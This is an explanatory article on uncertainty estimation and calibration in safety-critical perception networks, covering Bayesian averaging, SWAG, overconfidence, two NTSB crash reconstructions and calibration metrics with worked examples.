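# Uncertainty estimation in deep neural networks for safety-critical perception, with SWAG as a Bayesian baseline

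## What a perception network outputs and where its uncertainty comes from

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually a camera image or a medical scan, into a description of what the sensor captured, such as the colour of a traffic light, the outline of a pedestrian or the signs of an eye disease. Uncertainty estimation estimates how likely each description is to be wrong, so that a driver, doctor or control program can decide how far to rely on it. In May 2016, a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the driver died in the first fatal crash involving such a system. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, begin with this crash and suggest that the car might have made a better decision if its perception software had assigned high uncertainty to the mistake.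 This is guesswork, but researchers in the field care most about cases of this kind.

### From camera image to class probabilities

Take a car's camera and a network that sorts each image into one of three classes: pedestrian, cyclist or empty road. The image enters as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour. The network passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. A large network has millions of weights. Out of the last layer comes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

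$$p(y=c\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the full list of weights, $y$ the class and $z_c$ the score for class $c$; the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the scores are 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for empty road. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A program that needs a single answer picks the class with the highest probability, here pedestrian, and 0.84 is the network's confidence. The output of one network with one fixed set of weights is a point prediction, even though it consists of probabilities.

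The formula makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to one, so an image of something else still has all of its probability divided among pedestrian, cyclist and empty road. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same result as 3, 1 and 0.

Softmax values reflect the network's training data and often differ from the actual frequency of correct answers, so the 0.84 may not mean an 84% chance of being right. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) warn against this reading of softmax values in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, where they study a car that must read a traffic light through bad weather and obstructions.

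### How training settles on one set of weights

Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled images. For each image the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the example above the loss is 0.17 if the image really shows a pedestrian and 3.17 if it shows an empty road, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Most training recipes also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Over a training set of $N$ images the total is

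$$L(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this total in small steps. At each step it takes a random batch of images, estimates from them the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. The length of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. After many passes through the data, the engineer stops and keeps the final weights.

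Those final weights depend heavily on chance. A different random start or order of batches leads to different weights that fit the data just as well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection fifty times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the fifty networks had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points.

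The copies also disagreed on individual images. Two copies gave different answers for about half of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so much of this disagreement must be between two wrong answers. The disagreement is still useful as a warning signal, because it marks images on which trusting any one copy would be risky.

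The same thing happens in clinical software. D'Amour and colleagues built ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation of the last training phase. They plotted the calibration (how well stated probabilities match outcomes) of two versions, and it was similar on the four camera types used in training but clearly different on a fifth. The fifth camera type supplied only 287 images, but accuracy on them varied more between versions than sampling noise would easily explain. A hospital that tested a single version on only the four familiar camera types could not tell how that version would perform on the fifth.

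### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, when heavy rain half hides a pedestrian, the visible pixels may fit a signpost or a shadow about as well as they fit a person. Even a better-trained network could not reliably tell which it is, because the image does not contain enough information.

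Now suppose the rain stops and a moose walks into the road in full daylight, but no training image contained a moose. The image is clear, but the training data don't determine how the network should respond to such a shape, so networks that agree on every pedestrian may disagree about the moose. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and which more data could reduce.

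*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives two examples of uncertainty. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land on heads or tails, and studying the coin further will not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the engineer holds fixed. Adding a thermal camera to the car may make the person in the rain stand out clearly, removing uncertainty that no number of ordinary photographs could have removed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two classes that overlap when the data include one feature but separate when they include two. The second feature also increases epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data to fit.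 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore treats the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. That seems right, but the split is still useful. For a given car with given sensors, an engineer can use it to judge whether collecting more images of the same kind is worthwhile.

Kendall and Gal show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be high in different places in street scenes where a network labels every pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Where the network missed a footpath, the epistemic estimate was high but the aleatoric estimate was not. This example is a single image chosen as an illustration, but it fits their broader argument that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

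### When the world differs from the training set

Standard test images come from the same source as the training images. Under distribution shift, the data encountered in use differ from the training data, for example because there is more snow, a new camera or another city. D'Amour and colleagues write the training distribution as $P$ and the distribution in use as some $P' \neq P$. The correct class is usually still on the network's list, but it is harder to identify. An out-of-distribution input, such as the moose, is of a kind absent from training, and often none of the listed classes is correct.

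In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) test one network on both distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs. The network is trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For distribution shift, they corrupt the test photographs and check whether the network still classifies them correctly. For out-of-distribution inputs, they show it pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and check whether its confidence drops. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

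When the data can change in arbitrary ways, any method's estimate of uncertainty becomes as doubtful as the prediction itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with the coin example. An observer can estimate the coin's bias from a run of tosses, with a valid margin of error, but only if the same coin is used throughout.

### Averaging over weights instead of choosing one

If many weight settings fit the data, one response is to keep them all and give each a say in proportion to its plausibility. Bayes' rule supplies the proportions. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Then

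$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The prior $p(w)$ is how plausible the weights $w$ are before any data are seen. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels, which is the product of its softmax outputs for the correct classes. The posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$ is the probability distribution over weights given the data and the prior. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ only makes the posterior integrate to one.

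Ordinary training already moves the weights towards a peak of the posterior, if every weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $\alpha^2$. This is because the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior is then the training loss $L(w)$ with $\lambda = 1/\alpha^2$, apart from a constant. (The match is exact for plain SGD but looser with momentum, a common refinement that carries part of each step into the next.) But Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) insist in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that finding the peak is not Bayesian inference, because a single weight setting still makes every prediction.

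The Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior. For a new image $x$,

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

The Bayesian model average is the average of the softmax outputs of every possible network, with each output weighted by the posterior probability of that network's weights. This gives a predictive distribution, which is the probabilities a method assigns to the possible answers after any averaging over networks.

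*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) explains when averaging over plausible networks is useful. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a single spike at the chosen weights. This loses almost nothing if the posterior really is that narrow, or if all the plausible networks give the same answer for the image at hand. But modern networks usually have far more parameters than their data can determine, so choosing one set of weights discards the disagreement between candidates, which is the evidence that the moose is unfamiliar.

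The integral has no closed-form solution, because softmax outputs depend on the weights through layer upon layer of nonlinear functions. Brute force fails too. A grid with only two values per weight would have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network of a million weights. Nor does the posterior form one tidy hill that a few measurements could describe. It has many modes, regions of weight space where the posterior is high, and some of them connect in complicated ways. What remains is sampling. The Monte Carlo estimate draws $M$ weight settings $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from the posterior and averages their outputs:

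$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Averaging predictions over weight settings is easy, but drawing those settings from the posterior is hard. Izmailov and colleagues drew them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. For a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, they drew 870 weight settings and discarded 150 of them as warm-up. Each setting took 70,248 passes through the training set, for a total of about 61 million, whereas ordinary training needs at most a few hundred. They offer the method as a measurement tool, not for use in products.

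On ordinary test images, this near-exact average was more accurate than either a single network or an average of fifty independently trained networks. On badly corrupted images, it did worse than a single conventionally trained network. The Bayesian model average is therefore a sound target when new data resemble the training data, but a much less certain one under distribution shift. The posterior also covers only the weights of the chosen architecture, so it does not capture uncertainty about whether another architecture would have suited the task better.

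### From a distribution to a decision

Practical methods replace the posterior samples with alternatives that require less computation. SWAG (Maddox et al.) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights visited during a single training run. Other methods train several networks or avoid sampling. All of these methods address the first of three stages, producing a predictive distribution.

The next stage reduces that distribution to an uncertainty score. Averaging the outputs can hide how much the sampled networks disagree. Suppose three networks each give the figure in the rain a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian, and give the moose probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Both averages are 0.5, so a score computed from the average alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. Some scores therefore use the individual outputs as well. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice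 of method and the choice of score separately, because any method that produces several sets of outputs can be used with any score that works on such sets.

In the final stage, the system acts on the uncertainty score. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) lists options that include calling in a human and deferring the decision. Schäfers and colleagues give their simulated agents two simpler rules. One has the planner discard any camera reading whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and rely on what it had already inferred from earlier observations. The other has it keep every reading but give less weight to the uncertain ones.

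## Why a single network's confidence misleads

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has reconstructed two fatal crashes in which an automated driving system failed to recognise what was in front of the car. The reconstructions show fairly exactly what the software detected and when, so they help to show what a better uncertainty estimate might have changed.

### Two crashes

Kendall and Gal's example, the Florida crash of May 2016, involved a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's logs contain no sign that the software detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The car neither warned the driver nor braked. The camera images that investigators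 recovered did not show the crash, so the car's data cannot establish whether the system mistook the trailer for sky.

Tesla designed the system's collision warning and emergency braking for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic. If the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car braked only if the radar had also detected the object. US regulators asked a dozen other manufacturers, and none reported emergency braking designed for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

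A confidence score for each detected object would have changed nothing in Florida, because the software had no object to score. An uncertainty estimate for every region of the image might have been high around the trailer, but it would have helped only if it had triggered a response, such as an alarm. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond, so there was probably time for an alarm. The car chimed six times on that trip because it sensed no hands on the wheel, and the driver seems to have touched the wheel each time, since the louder second chime never followed. He could have done that without watching the road, so this is weak evidence that an alarm would have saved him.

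The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. This time the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its label for her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

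| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
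| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator, who was supposed to step in, had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone.

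The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty that the planning software did not use. The NTSB timeline does not give confidences, so each label may have had a high or low one. If the planner had braked because of the unstable label 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV could have stopped well short of the pedestrian. It was then about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph. Uber limited automated braking to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s³, and a simple calculation with these limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. But a planner that brakes for every unstable label would also brake for many harmless objects, which Uber was trying to avoid.

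Other fixes would not have required an uncertainty estimate. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's track when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is the company's own assessment of a case it already knew.

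Neither crash is a clear-cut example of a network giving one wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers have mostly studied that simpler failure in image classifiers, where they can measure it and trace its causes.

### Why training inflates confidence

The training loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even when every training answer is already right. The pedestrian image from the previous section has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and empty road, which give a confidence of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. Tripling them gives 0.997 and 0.003. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent can always reduce it further by enlarging the scores. Weight decay works against this, because larger scores generally require larger weights.

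Wrong answers also limit how large the scores grow during training. If the image had shown a cyclist, doubling the scores would have raised the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. But a large network can classify almost all of its training images correctly, so few mistakes remain to limit the scores. It still makes mistakes on new images, and it makes them with the enlarged scores.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both networks were trained on 45,000 images and tested on 10,000. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions,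 was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet.

Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time to find out what had changed since LeNet. Adding layers or widening them could reduce classification errors but increased the expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. More weight decay improved calibration, even well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. An engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to get an overconfident network. The study reports that these choices are associated with miscalibration but does not claim to have shown that they cause it.

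Their most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from following a single 110-layer ResNet through training. After 250 passes through the data they lowered the learning rate, and both the error and the loss on test images dropped at once. From then on, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probabilities got worse. Engineers usually look for overfitting as a rise in test error, so they could easily miss this.

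The size of the problem depends on the task. Most networks in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%, but a 152-layer ResNet that read house numbers had an ECE of only 0.4%. It was wrong on just 2% of test images, which leaves little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Confidence far from the training data

Inflated scores explain overconfidence on images like those in the training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a separate result about how networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) behave on images nothing like those in the training set. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

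Each ReLU is either on or off for a given image. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, one for each pattern of on and off units that can occur, and the scores are linear in this sense within each region. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

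Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ move outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave a region and come back to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on a single linear formula applies. With two classes, the difference between their scores is

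$$z_1-z_2=\alpha g+b$$

where $g$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the region and, for $g$, on the direction of $x$. The probability of class 1 is then $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha g+b)})$.

Suppose $g=0.5$ and $b=-1$, and the formula already applies at $\alpha=1$. The score difference there is −0.5, so the network picks class 2 with confidence 0.62. At $\alpha=10$ the difference is 4, and the network picks class 1 with confidence 0.98. At $\alpha=20$ the difference is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. The input has only moved further from anything in the training set, without any new evidence for class 1. If $g$ were negative, the confidence in class 2 would approach 1 instead.

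With more than two classes, the network's confidence likewise approaches 100% for the class whose score grows fastest. The proof fails only where two classes' linear formulas are identical apart from the constant, or in rare directions where the fastest-growing scores tie. Hein and colleagues consider the first exception very unlikely in a normally trained network.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a maximum and $\alpha$ cannot grow without limit. To see whether it still matters, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and looked for the smallest $\alpha$ at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then brought the scaled pixels back into the valid range. Across the four networks they tested, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting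 noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

The misleading confidence comes from the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. Gillis and Trappenberg list a Bayesian treatment of the last layer as a remedy for ReLU networks.

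### Objects that belong to no class

A moose in the road can cause trouble even without extreme pixel values, because softmax still divides all of the probability among the three known classes. The confidence need not be high, since the network could give each class one third. But it might also give one third each to a badly blurred pedestrian, so the output cannot show that an object belongs to none of the classes.

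Networks rarely assign near-equal probabilities to the classes when shown unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where equal probabilities would mean a confidence of 0.10. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 0.80 on house numbers, 0.74 on classrooms and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, so it carries some information, but it is a poor way to detect them. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

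One response is to show the network meaningless images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, which they altered to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not suffer. But average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show different things. The moose is closer to the CIFAR-100 case, because it would appear in a normal road scene.

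Another option is to add a class for everything else. Uber's software had one and labelled Herzberg "other" several times, but the planner treated objects with that label as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. An "unknown" label makes a car safer only if the planner responds to it by driving more cautiously.

### Temperature scaling

If a network's scores are too large, the simplest correction is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. The corrected confidence is

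$$\hat q=\max_c\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Dividing the pedestrian example's scores of 3, 1 and 0 by $T=2$ gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores, so the answer is still pedestrian and the method does not affect accuracy.

Guo and colleagues choose $T$ after training, with the network's weights fixed. They use the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is also the training loss, on labelled images that the network was not trained on. The search takes a fraction of a second. The fitted $T$ reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, and from 5.5% to 1.9% on a 152-layer ResNet for ImageNet. More flexible corrections mostly did no better. When they allowed a separate factor for each class, the fitted factors were almost equal, which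 suggests that most of the miscalibration was a matter of overall scale. A correction with a full matrix of factors overfitted badly and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

These results depend on the assumption, which Guo and colleagues state, that the images used to fit $T$ and those encountered later come from the same distribution. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) likewise describes the standard method as a tool for data from a single domain.

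Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class a lead of 4 points on every image. Its confidence is 0.98, but it is right on only 80% of the images. Dividing the lead by a temperature of about 2.9 lowers the confidence to 0.80, which matches the accuracy. In fog, accuracy drops to 60%, but the lead shrinks only to 3 points. With the same temperature, the confidence is 0.74, which is again too high. The right temperature for fog would be about 7.4, but finding it requires labelled foggy images, and a car driving in fog for the first time has none. Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with temperature scaling both on images similar to the training data and on images from a different distribution.

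A single temperature also can't identify the images on which the network is unreliable. In a two-class problem, it lowers every confidence without changing their order, so a system that refers its least confident 5% of images to a human still refers the same images. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the ReLU problem either. With $T=2$, the network needs twice the score difference to reach the same confidence, but a large enough $\alpha$ still produces that difference.

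### Are newer networks better calibrated?

Guo and colleagues tested networks from 2017 or earlier, and their findings do not fully apply to later designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared many generations of image classifiers. The newest models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image). These include vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Calibration also worsened less with model size and distribution shift than in older networks. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining (earlier training on a large general collection of images) fully explained the difference, so the architecture seems to matter.

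This is good evidence against the claim that more accurate networks are always more overconfident. The claim persists even though the networks it was based on are no longer current. In 2025, Lafage and colleagues still wrote that deep networks are often poorly calibrated, citing Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues' results are weak evidence about a pretrained vision transformer in a new car. The ReLU theorem does not cover vision transformers either, because their layers are not piecewise linear, but they may still be unsafe on strange inputs.

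Accuracy and calibration can conflict during training, so the version of a network with the best accuracy may not have the best calibration. Lafage and colleagues therefore designed their software library to save the best version for each measure separately.

Good calibration on familiar data also holds only on average. If a network is right on 95% of its test images and reports a confidence of 0.95 on each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 5% are wrong. The test guarantees nothing about images from a new sensor, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their eye-disease networks.

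## How uncertainty estimates are scored

A car's network classifies each of 100 camera frames as showing a pedestrian or an empty road. On 80 frames its confidence is 0.95, and 72 of those answers are right. On the other 20 its confidence is 0.65, and 10 are right. Overall, the network is wrong on 18% of frames.

Whether these confidences are good depends on how they are used. If a planner weighs the drawbacks of braking against the chance of hitting someone, predictions made with 0.95 confidence must be right about 95% of the time. If a system refers doubtful frames to a human, wrong answers only have to get lower confidence than right ones. Some scores measure one of these qualities, and others combine both.

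### Proper scoring rules

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the training loss without weight decay, averaged over test frames. With two classes, a wrong answer at confidence 0.95 leaves 0.05 for the correct class, so the 100 frames give

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{72\ln 0.95+8\ln 0.05+10\ln 0.65+10\ln 0.35}{100}\approx 0.425$$

The eight confident errors account for more than half of this.

The Brier score uses squared differences instead of logarithms. For $K$ classes, the score of one frame is

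$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(p_c-\delta_c)^2$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\delta_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average over the 100 frames is 0.1285. Lower is better for both scores.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a network is right on 90% of frames of a certain kind and assigns its predictions a confidence of $q$. Its expected NLL is $-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$ and its expected Brier score is $0.9(1-q)^2+0.1q^2$. Both are lowest at $q=0.9$. Absolute error is not proper because its expected value, $0.9(1-q)+0.1q$, keeps falling as $q$ rises and is lowest at $q=1$.

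Proper scores still have weaknesses. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, warn that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities. If the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05 on one of the 100 frames, the NLL would have risen from 0.425 to 0.487, but the Brier score only from 0.1285 to 0.1295. By contrast, the Brier score barely responds to the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a person steps into the road in one frame out of 1,000, but a network always puts the chance at one in 10,000. Its expected NLL is about 18% worse than if it had stated the true rate, while its expected Brier score is less than 0.1% worse. NLL is therefore more useful for rare hazards, even though a few frames can dominate it.

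Ovadia and colleagues also describe how the Brier score splits into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the question of whether each answer is right, the example gives

$$0.1476-0.0256+0.0065=0.1285$$

The uncertainty term is $0.82\times0.18$, the score from always stating the average accuracy as the confidence. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group (0.90 and 0.50) lies from that average. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over frames. Perfect calibration would remove only the reliability term, 0.0065. Separating the frames the network usually gets right from those it gets right half the time improves the score more.

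### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The example's two points, (0.95, 0.90) and (0.65, 0.50), lie below the diagonal because the network is overconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. In the example, the point further from the diagonal represents only a fifth of the frames.

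The ECE weights each bin by its size. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the 100 frames, this is $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.15=0.07$. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

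The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfidence is usually more dangerous. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the absolute value bars from the formula. The resulting signed calibration error is negative when overconfidence predominates and positive when underconfidence does. In the example, it is −0.07.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the signed version of the ECE. If 16 of the 20 uncertain frames had been right instead of 10, the network would have been underconfident on them by 0.15. The signed error would then be $-0.04+0.03=-0.01$, although the ECE would still be 0.07. Seligmann and colleagues report both versions, although they found that cancellation was rarely a problem in their experiments because most models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on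 nearly all of them.

### How the bins affect the ECE

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. If 16 of the uncertain frames are right and a single bin covers all confidences from 0.5 to 1, its average confidence is 0.89 and its accuracy is 0.88. The ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.01 without any change in the network.

If bins are so narrow that each holds only one prediction, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, so it shows a gap even if the network is perfectly calibrated. With all confidences close to 0.95, such a network would have an ECE of about 0.095. Chance also affects the two-bin example, where a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would average an ECE of about 0.03 on 100 frames. The measured 0.07 is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems.

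*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice for estimating the expected calibration error (ECE). Because networks tend to be very confident, one or two of these bins usually determine most of the result, according to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias, but no choice of bins solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for a squared version of the ECE, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value without assumptions about the data.

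The number of bins matters more in some settings than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for a language model that mostly stated the same few confidences. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel and found that going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE of most methods or their ranking. The huge number of pixels in images probably helps. A small difference in ECE on a few hundred frames deserves much less trust.

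### AUROC and false alarms

A system that flags doubtful answers needs a confidence threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 flags the 20 uncertain frames. These include 10 of the 18 errors, a detection rate of 56%, and 10 of the 82 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 12%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

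The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has $82\times18=1476$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 676, so the AUROC is $(720+338)/1476\approx0.72$.

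The AUROC does not measure how many errors a network makes. Suppose a better network has the same confidence on each frame but gets all 20 uncertain frames right. Its error rate falls from 18% to 8%, but its AUROC also falls, from 0.72 to 0.39, because all its remaining errors are confident ones. An engineer choosing by AUROC would pick the network with more than twice as many errors.

Safety engineers often care about the part of the curve where the system catches nearly all errors. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of correct answers that a system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of errors. With 18 errors, catching 17 gives only 94%, so the threshold must catch all 18, and the most confident error alone determines the result. In the example, the system would have to flag every frame, so its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

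Researchers use the same two scores for out-of-distribution inputs, with familiar and unfamiliar images in place of right and wrong answers. NLL, the Brier score and the ECE can't be used here, because none of the network's classes is correct for an unknown object. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the tester chooses. The 95% can refer to either group, and Hein and colleagues used it for the share of familiar photographs accepted.

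### Risk and coverage

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering all 100 frames gives a risk of 18% at 100% coverage. Answering only the 80 confident frames reduces the risk to 10% at 80% coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage across all thresholds, so a hospital can use it to find how many scans its doctors must review to reach a given error rate.

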